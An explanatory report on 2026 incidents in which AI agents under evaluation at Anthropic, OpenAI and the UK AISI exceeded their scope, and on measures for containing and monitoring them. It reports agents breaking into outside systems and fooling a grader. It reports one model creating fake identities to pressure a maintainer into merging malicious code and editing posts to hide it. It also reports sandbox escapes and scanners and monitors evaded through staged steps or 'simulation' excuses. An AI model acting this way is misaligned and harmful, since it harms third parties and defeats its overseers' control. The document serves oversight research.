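Some of the 198 tasks may be possible but very hard. But Wijk and colleagues cite an estimate by ExploitGym's makers that 30 to 40% of the target programs can't be exploited in the intended way. If the same share applies to tasks, about 270 to 360 are impossible, well over 198, so either the estimate is too high or models have received credit for some impossible tasks. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the board the longer it let them work, so difficulty was not the only factor.

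The two investigations differ on what the agents were looking for at Hugging Face. OpenAI says they were looking for solutions, while Wijk and colleagues conclude that they were mostly trying to learn how the scorer worked. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flags, but they expected a grader to read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. Much of their hacking was an attempt to fool this grader. OpenAI's version of the test didn't have one, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags.

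Wijk and colleagues' review has several limits. OpenAI chose the dates it covered and could remove non-public information, although the researchers say they disclosed any case where it withheld something important to their conclusions. They couldn't question the main model because OpenAI had closed off access to it. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the researchers had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, do much of the reading. They caught it making errors and couldn't rule out that it had misled them. The counts of agents and messages are probably more reliable than the accounts of what individual agents were thinking.

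### Deliberate internet access at AISI

AISI gave its agents internet access because they needed to download tools and because a human attacker would have it too. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of one evaluation, which tested seven models on two simulated networks. In 10 of those runs, agents went beyond the exercise and took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations.

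In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities, and used them to pressure a maintainer to approve the change. When someone publicly challenged the code, it edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused the change. AISI found no evidence that any of the 19 actions caused real harm, but it acknowledges that only human vigilance prevented harm in several cases.

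The agents ran in virtual machines and used a connection that AISI had given them. None tried to break out or attack AISI's own systems, so this was not a sandbox escape. AISI admits that it had accepted the risk of such a connection with earlier models and didn't reconsider quickly enough as models improved.

Some prompts also contained mistakes, which in a number of runs led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the exercise without going beyond its intended limits. That explains only part of the behaviour, because agents in other runs went beyond those limits even with all the instructions they needed for the exercise. AISI hadn't told the agents to leave real people alone, because it had assumed that models with safety training didn't need that instruction.

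The misbehaviour began on 25 July, when nobody was watching the evaluation itself for actions outside its scope. On 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. Staff looked at the agent's activity within minutes and stopped every run within an hour.

Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the 19 actions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that these occurred in nine of the model's 43 runs, or 21%. GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved in one of its 35 runs, or 3%. The runs were not independent, though, because one agent left public instructions and accounts that later agents found and used.

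### The cases side by side

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Internet open by mistake | No direct access, but runs shared a package service | Internet open on purpose |
| Instructions | "No internet access", which was false, and no stated scope | Use only the intended weakness | No rule against involving real people |
| Solvability | Some agents couldn't reach the practice target | 198 of 898 tasks never solved | Faulty prompts made some runs look unsolvable |
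| Monitoring | No effective live monitoring | Several warnings, but testing continued or resumed | General security monitoring only |
| Detection | Search of old transcripts, up to seven months later | Alert eight days after the break-in began | Alert after three days |

In each case, at least some agents had no obvious way to finish the task as intended. Anthropic's and AISI's agents were not clearly told what was off limits, but OpenAI's agents knew which method they had to use and put enormous effort into getting around that rule.

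### Was the tooling or the model at fault?

In July, Anthropic called its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". It argued that Claude had followed its instructions under a false belief that the testers had created. It also said that Claude hadn't broken out of anything or pursued a goal of its own, and that the newest of the three models had stopped by itself.

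By September, Anthropic had changed its mind. It conceded that it shouldn't have inferred Claude's beliefs from what Claude wrote, and it now found two kinds of misaligned behaviour. One was biased reasoning, in which the model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on. The other was recklessness, a tendency to keep pursuing the task even when this could cause harm.

The best evidence comes from experiments in which Anthropic restarted a model partway through the original run and changed what it saw. When Anthropic made it clearer that Mythos 5 was on the real internet, the model more often acknowledged that it might do harm, but it attacked about as often as before and stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. If the attack had been an honest mistake, weaker evidence should have made more difference.

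Anthropic also showed Mythos 5 the results of single commands from the run without the earlier context, and it was much more likely to recognise a real system. This comparison is weaker evidence than the restarts, because the missing context presumably included the prompt's claim that there was no internet, which might mislead even an unbiased reader.

The good news in July was that the internal research model had stopped by itself in the original run, but it usually continued the attack when Anthropic restarted it from earlier points, so it may have stopped the first time by luck. Opus 4.7 did better in one respect, because it went ahead much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. A prompt that clearly stated the scope might therefore have stopped Opus 4.7, but probably not Mythos 5.

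Anthropic then built a simulated version of the PyPI exercise and ran several models in it. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The set-up was the same for each model, so faulty tooling can't explain the difference. But the newer models did harm only after stating, correctly this time, that they were in a simulation, so it is less certain how they would behave on the real internet.

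AISI researchers Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found the same problem when they recreated the July evaluation as a simulation for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. Mythos 5 often justified its attacks with invalid arguments that its targets were simulated people. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, but to a lesser degree. The researchers therefore advise evaluators to count such behaviour as evidence of misalignment even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Anthropic itself judged the model's behaviour in the AISI case to be severe.

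A false belief is an even weaker excuse in OpenAI's case. Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognised the attack on Hugging Face as out of scope and unethical, but joined in because they thought it would help the other agents. OpenAI calls the behaviour misaligned and found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for cheating and for probing their surroundings.

Good evidence also supports the tooling explanation. In OpenAI's early experiments, agents were more than 100 times less likely to attack systems outside the task when the same kind of test used the scaffold and instructions from its commercial products. Anthropic still believes that its incidents wouldn't have happened if the exercises had been offline as intended. The tooling faults were thus necessary for the harm, at least at Anthropic, but they don't explain why some models attacked so much more readily than others.

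People who accept this account can still disagree about what to fix first. AISI (2026) considers misalignment a contributing cause but insists that a test environment must prevent harm however the model behaves. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

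Biased reasoning can also mislead the tools meant to catch it. Anthropic tested a new monitor that reads a model's written reasoning after a run. It flagged the other incidents Anthropic tried it on but missed the one involving Mythos 5, because the monitor also accepted the model's argument that everything was simulated. Monitors that block dangerous actions as they happen caught this behaviour reliably.

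Most of the evidence about Anthropic's incidents comes from Anthropic, although a company has little to gain from concluding that its own model was more to blame than it first said. In September, Anthropic signed an agreement for METR to investigate all four incidents for an initial eight weeks, with access to transcripts and staff. METR's October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is no substitute for that investigation, because it relied only on the company's internal report and involved none of that access. METR also runs its own agent evaluations, and METR (2026) said in August that a first scan had found no evidence of agents hacking outsiders.

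## What would it take to test and contain agents safely?

In August 2026, Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to commit to a set of practices. AISI published its own lessons the same month. One of the two organisations had left its network open by mistake and the other had done so on purpose, but their lists overlap a good deal.

Anthropic says it singles out hacking tests because they reward a model for persistence and creativity in getting around obstacles, and because evaluators run them many thousands of times.

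### Why small risks add up

Suppose each run has a 1-in-100,000 chance of causing harm outside the test. That sounds safe, but Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 runs. The chance of at least one failure among that many is

1 − (1 − 0.00001)¹⁴¹⁰⁰⁶ ≈ 76%.

To bring this below 1%, the chance per run would have to be less than about 1 in 14 million.

The calculation assumes that runs fail independently. But runs share settings, so one wrong network rule can expose hundreds at once. Failures therefore come in clusters, which happen less often than the formula implies but are worse when they do. In Anthropic's first search, for example, four of the six bad runs were attempts at the same exercise.

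Evaluators also can't establish such a low risk by only watching agents behave well. If *n* independent runs produce no failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* (with 95% confidence). Showing that the failure rate is below 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 runs without a failure, and those runs would have to resemble the ones that come later. So a test needs barriers that work even if the agent misbehaves.

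### Before the run

Anthropic admits that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It now asks evaluators to verify that configuration before every evaluation, because a sealed sandbox may not stay sealed from one week to the next.

By default, the sandbox should have no internet access except a connection to the model's provider. The access keys should stay outside the sandbox, so the agent can't copy them and use them for something else. AISI used to grant internet access routinely in its hacking tests, but now requires a justification. It is also building finer network controls so that tests can be somewhat realistic without full internet access. If a partner's test of an unreleased model needs the internet, Anthropic first works out with the partner whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes out of scope.

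Checking the settings finds only the mistakes that someone thought to look for. Anthropic therefore asks evaluators to have the model attack the sandbox before the real test. The model examines the configuration for weaknesses, then tries to escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. People supervise closely, the model has no internet access, and ideally a second sandbox surrounds the first. A misaligned model could find a way out and not report it, but the exercise can still reveal a lot. According to OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published in October, the company's strongest models escaped hardened virtual machines, found new paths to the internet and communicated between tasks that were supposed to be isolated.

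Evaluators should also check that every task is solvable. Anthropic asks only that tasks be solvable in principle, while AISI is adding a stricter check that the agent can solve them by the intended route. The stricter check matters for tests like OpenAI's ExploitGym, where a task could be solvable by exploiting some other weakness but impossible under its own rules.

Finally, the prompt should state which targets, actions and networks are in scope, using instructions instead of claims about the environment. If someone has left a connection open, the instruction "You should not access the internet" still applies, whereas the claim "You do not have internet access" is false, as it was in Anthropic's incidents.

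Even a clear instruction can conflict with another one. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model working on a public benchmark, with instructions to post its results only to the company's Slack. The benchmark's instructions said to submit results to GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a way past the sandbox's restrictions, where earlier models had given up, and submitted its results to GitHub. A scope statement should therefore say that it overrides anything the agent reads later.

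### During the run

Anthropic asks its partners to monitor the agent's reasoning, actions and network activity continuously, using a monitor that is given the scope of the exercise. If the agent goes outside that scope, the monitor alerts a person and ends the run. AISI, which had only general security monitoring in July, is introducing similar monitors.

In its own evaluations, Anthropic uses a classifier that checks for aggressive probing, escape attempts and unexpected internet access. The classifier blocks the action before the tool call runs, which matters because some actions, such as messaging a stranger or publishing a package, can't be undone.

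A monitor that checks each action separately can miss a plan spread over many steps. In another of OpenAI's examples, a scanner blocked the long-running model, which then got around the scanner in stages that could each look acceptable alone. OpenAI now also has a monitor that reviews the whole run so far and can pause it until the user has looked at it.

OpenAI tested this by replaying a small set of cases in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. One miss was a command to kill every process the model had permission to kill. It did no harm because it timed out, so the low severity rating partly reflects luck.

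### After the run

Live monitors miss some problems, so evaluators also need to search the transcripts afterwards. Anthropic's first search missed an incident because it covered only the runs that the company believed could have been online. The search has to check whether the isolation worked, so evaluators should not assume that it did when choosing transcripts.

Such searches also find near misses. When Anthropic scanned its recent internal evaluations, it found that models had used various configuration mistakes, though none of these led to a break-in elsewhere. It found no case of a model breaking through its sandbox tooling to reach something off limits.

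Disclosure matters partly because victims may not know they have been attacked, as happened with the organisations in Anthropic's incidents. It also prompts others to check their own records. Anthropic began its review because of OpenAI's announcement, then urged other AI developers to carry out their own. AISI notified GitHub before publishing its report, and the two worked together to remove what the agents had left behind.

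### OpenAI's measures of November 2026

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, covers models from training to public release. The most detailed account is *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞. OpenAI distinguishes three stages (research, use by its own staff, and public release) and requires a safety review before a model moves from one to the next.

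During research, OpenAI relies mostly on isolation and monitoring, because it doesn't think alignment alone can yet prevent harm. Its most advanced models now train without a live internet connection, a change it announced in October (Campbell, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, 2026). The agents run inside a sandbox with limited permissions, a virtual machine, and a network boundary around the whole group of computers. Teams of OpenAI's strongest models continually try to break through these barriers. If a monitor detects that a model has reached the internet, the system pages the security staff and stops the job automatically.

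The stopping is the work of a central system that OpenAI's *Control Room* introduces. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), from a Chinese news site, explains the steps:

1. The monitor sends Control Room the identifier of the job.
2. When the job next asks for output from the model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission.
3. If someone has marked the job as stopped, the software refuses the request.

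This takes up to 35 seconds because the permission check uses a temporary copy of the list, and OpenAI is trying to shorten the delay. A stop works even if the researchers' programs have no stop function. If Control Room fails or someone tampers with it, the software refuses all requests from the jobs it covers. This is safer than letting the jobs continue, but a fault in one system can then halt OpenAI's frontier research.

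At 40 tokens a second, an agent can write 1,400 tokens in 35 seconds, enough for dozens of short commands. Cutting off the model may not end a program the agent has already started, so the sandbox still has to contain that program.

Deciding to stop an agent can take far longer than stopping it. On 20 September, an agent in training found a limited route to the internet and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The monitor detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but the job wasn't stopped for two and a half hours. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added blocks in two independent layers. An automatic stop would be a more important improvement than those blocks because it would have prevented most of the delay.

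OpenAI has also begun to write safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, about the risk a system poses. A safety case for a training run might cite the results of attempted escapes to argue that agents can't reach the internet, and also argue that staff would notice and stop an agent that did. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement-learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that they are hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. If the evidence falls short, OpenAI may stop the training or hold back the release. The company still judges its own safety cases, though, since an internal advisory group checks these decisions and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board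 oversees them.

The strictest isolation applies only to research. Once OpenAI's staff start using a model in their daily work, it can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages and source code, which OpenAI describes as a major change in risk. Safety then depends more on alignment, classifiers and monitoring. For example, employees who use Codex must normally turn on "Auto-Review", which checks for risky actions and refers them back to the user.

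### When safeguards fail together

If three barriers each fail in 1% of attempts and their failures are independent, all three will fail together in one attempt in a million. But if one attempt in a thousand involves something that defeats all three, the agent will get through about a thousand times as often. A fourth barrier with the same weakness would barely lower that rate.

The incidents involved several shared weaknesses. OpenAI's package service gave agents both internet access and a place to exchange messages, so one compromised service undermined two kinds of isolation. In Anthropic's PyPI case, the monitor accepted the model's own excuse. An evaluator who uses one model to attack the sandbox, monitor the run and read the transcripts has the same problem, because a blind spot in that model affects all three checks.

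People can also be the shared weakness. Green writes that after agents crashed the package service in July, OpenAI rebuilt it without patching a Linux flaw that had been public for weeks. By 19 July, agents had administrator rights on one of OpenAI's research clusters.

Safeguards can also fail together because the model is highly capable. A model that is better at finding software flaws is a greater threat to every software barrier, and may also be better at avoiding monitors.

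OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a design rule meant to address this: breaking into one workload or supporting service should not, by itself, give an agent access to the internet or other internal networks. OpenAI has removed shared services that might be vulnerable and reduced permanent privileges. These changes make the barriers less dependent on each other, but nobody has measured by how much.

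### Would an agent leave an open sandbox?

Since some barriers will fail, it matters what an agent does when it finds an opening. In *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, O’Rahilly and Kaviani (2026) tested this on Anthropic's Claude models. They gave each agent a routine task in a deliberately weakened sandbox and placed something outside the sandbox that would help it finish. *Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test has 26 such sandboxes, and *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe* (Loupia, 2026) reports more than 1,700 scenarios. A hardened outer sandbox kept the agents away from real systems.

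*Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026) gives the fullest figures. The recent models, Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 series, reached outside or tried to in 21 to 32% of scenarios. In 0.6 to 1.6%, they misused what they found, using it without reasonable grounds to think they were allowed to. The misuse rate was 12.7% for Mythos 5.1 and 25.8% for Mythos 5. The newer models are therefore much less likely to do harm once they are out, but they still often look for a way out.

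Anthropic added a description of the sandbox and its limits to the prompt, and told the agent to stop and report if it lacked a permission. This reduced how often models reached outside it by 68 to 96%, to about 2% or less for the recent models. The result supports the advice to state the scope explicitly, but it doesn't show whether instructions work better than descriptions, because the added text contained both.

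Anthropic also tested auto mode, which checks an agent's actions before they run. Cross (2026), in *AI Agent Escapes Hit 32% Without Guardrails*, reports that it blocked 96 to 100% of misuse cases in offline replays. Those figures probably overstate its effectiveness somewhat, because Anthropic had used Siren to tune auto mode as well as to test it, and an agent in a recording can't respond to a block by trying something else. With clear rules, auto mode and a tool for reporting weaknesses all in place, misuse fell to zero for five models and to 0.1% for Mythos 5.

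Finding no misuse in 1,700 scenarios doesn't rule out a true rate of about 1 in 570, if each scenario counts as one independent run. At that rate, 141,006 equally tempting runs would produce around 250 cases of misuse. Most real runs are far less tempting, and Anthropic warns that the results don't predict rates in ordinary use and that none of these measures replaces a properly configured sandbox.

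*When an agent can escape* (claudenews, 2026), a blog commentary, highlights Anthropic's caution that newer models may behave better because they suspect a test. Anthropic hasn't established why they improved, though training on respecting boundaries may have helped. If suspicion explains much of the improvement, the models could behave worse in a real sandbox that someone has accidentally left open.

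### Realism, missed warnings and delay

A sealed test is less realistic than an open one. A model that can't download its usual tools may look less dangerous than it is. Evaluators can copy software and websites into a closed network, but copying takes work and the copies soon go out of date. Even in a realistic environment, an agent may not treat its surroundings as real, as the Mythos 5 runs showed.

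OpenAI accepts that tests will never quite match actual use, and recommends following them with limited, monitored use that staff can pause or reverse. This works only where the monitoring is switched on. When OpenAI gave this advice on 20 July, it said it had seen no serious circumvention since resuming internal use of its long-running model. A week earlier, agents in one of its evaluations had broken into Hugging Face. The company later acknowledged that its monitoring had focused on internal use and frontier training, and hadn't covered every run with tools.

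Monitors can also produce so many false alarms that people start ignoring the alarms. Suppose 1 run in 100,000 is dangerous, and the monitor catches all of those but also wrongly flags 1 harmless run in 1,000. Over 141,006 runs, it raises about 141 false alarms and one or two real ones. Someone who dismisses every alarm will be right 99% of the time. This may partly explain why staff at OpenAI and Anthropic dismissed warnings that turned out to be correct.

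OpenAI's procedure is meant to keep staff from dismissing alarms out of habit. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more thorough automated investigators. If a breach of a critical boundary seems likely, the system pages three teams, who must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

That won't help if the monitor never raises an alarm. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki has said that a model's reasoning doesn't always accurately reflect its motives, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Network traffic records don't have this weakness, which is a good reason for Anthropic's advice to watch traffic and actions as well as reasoning.

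These measures are expensive and delay other work. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the cost of running the monitored models. It also reports "great cost and delays to frontier research". In August, a significant number of its jobs were still waiting to move to more secure systems, and its largest planned reinforcement-learning run was on hold. Safety research was also delayed, although OpenAI moved it first. Anthropic temporarily reassigned about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new product features.

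Skipping these precautions can cause delays too. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI halted a large part of its work in research clusters, later paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks, and lost another 11 days in September and October. Anthropic stopped outside hacking tests of its unreleased models after its own incidents. The case for accepting some delay is therefore strong for runs with capable models, tools and reduced safeguards, but much weaker for low-risk work such as the log-repair task.

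### What laws and standards require

No accepted standard certifies that a sandbox can hold a capable agent. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* cites ISO 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI, but that standard doesn't rate the strength of a sandbox. OpenAI also supports two California bills, one on standards for AI auditors and one on independent safety assessments, and wants to develop voluntary standards with other AI companies. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* asks governments to require developers to secure the systems they control.

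In the United States, state laws mostly regulate how developers document and report risks. CPO Magazine reports that California, New York and Illinois all require frameworks for reducing those risks. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days in California and, from January 2027, within 72 hours in New York. Illinois will also require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor could examine a company's test environments, but without a standard, the auditor would have to decide what counts as good enough.

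These laws apply to developers, but an outside company built the environment in which Anthropic's incidents happened, and AISI is part of the British government. The most specific rules for testers like these may be the practices that Anthropic asks its partners to follow.

CPO Magazine also describes a proposed federal law that would let the Department of Homeland Security have an out-of-control model shut down, and would fine a developer up to $20 million a day for failing to comply. This power helps only once someone knows which model is responsible, and in July OpenAI took a week to discover that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face.

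The European Union's AI Act gives regulators more direct powers. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market, and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month. But the Act excludes research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market. Some lawyers argue that this exclusion covers the companies' tests, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026).

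The wording also allows the opposite view. The exclusion doesn't extend to testing in real-world conditions, and an agent that breaks into a real company is plainly operating in them, even though nobody at OpenAI or Anthropic meant it to. The exclusion also seems a poor fit for tests of models that are already on sale. The hardest case is a research model that a company never intends to release, and most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on one. OpenAI's framework for complying with the Act covers released models, but it covers internal ones only "in some cases", where the risk comes from circumventing oversight.

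The Commission has reportedly asked both companies how they contain and test their models. On 4 December, Reuters cited a Bloomberg report that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of both as early as that month. Those investigations could force a decision on how far the exclusion goes.
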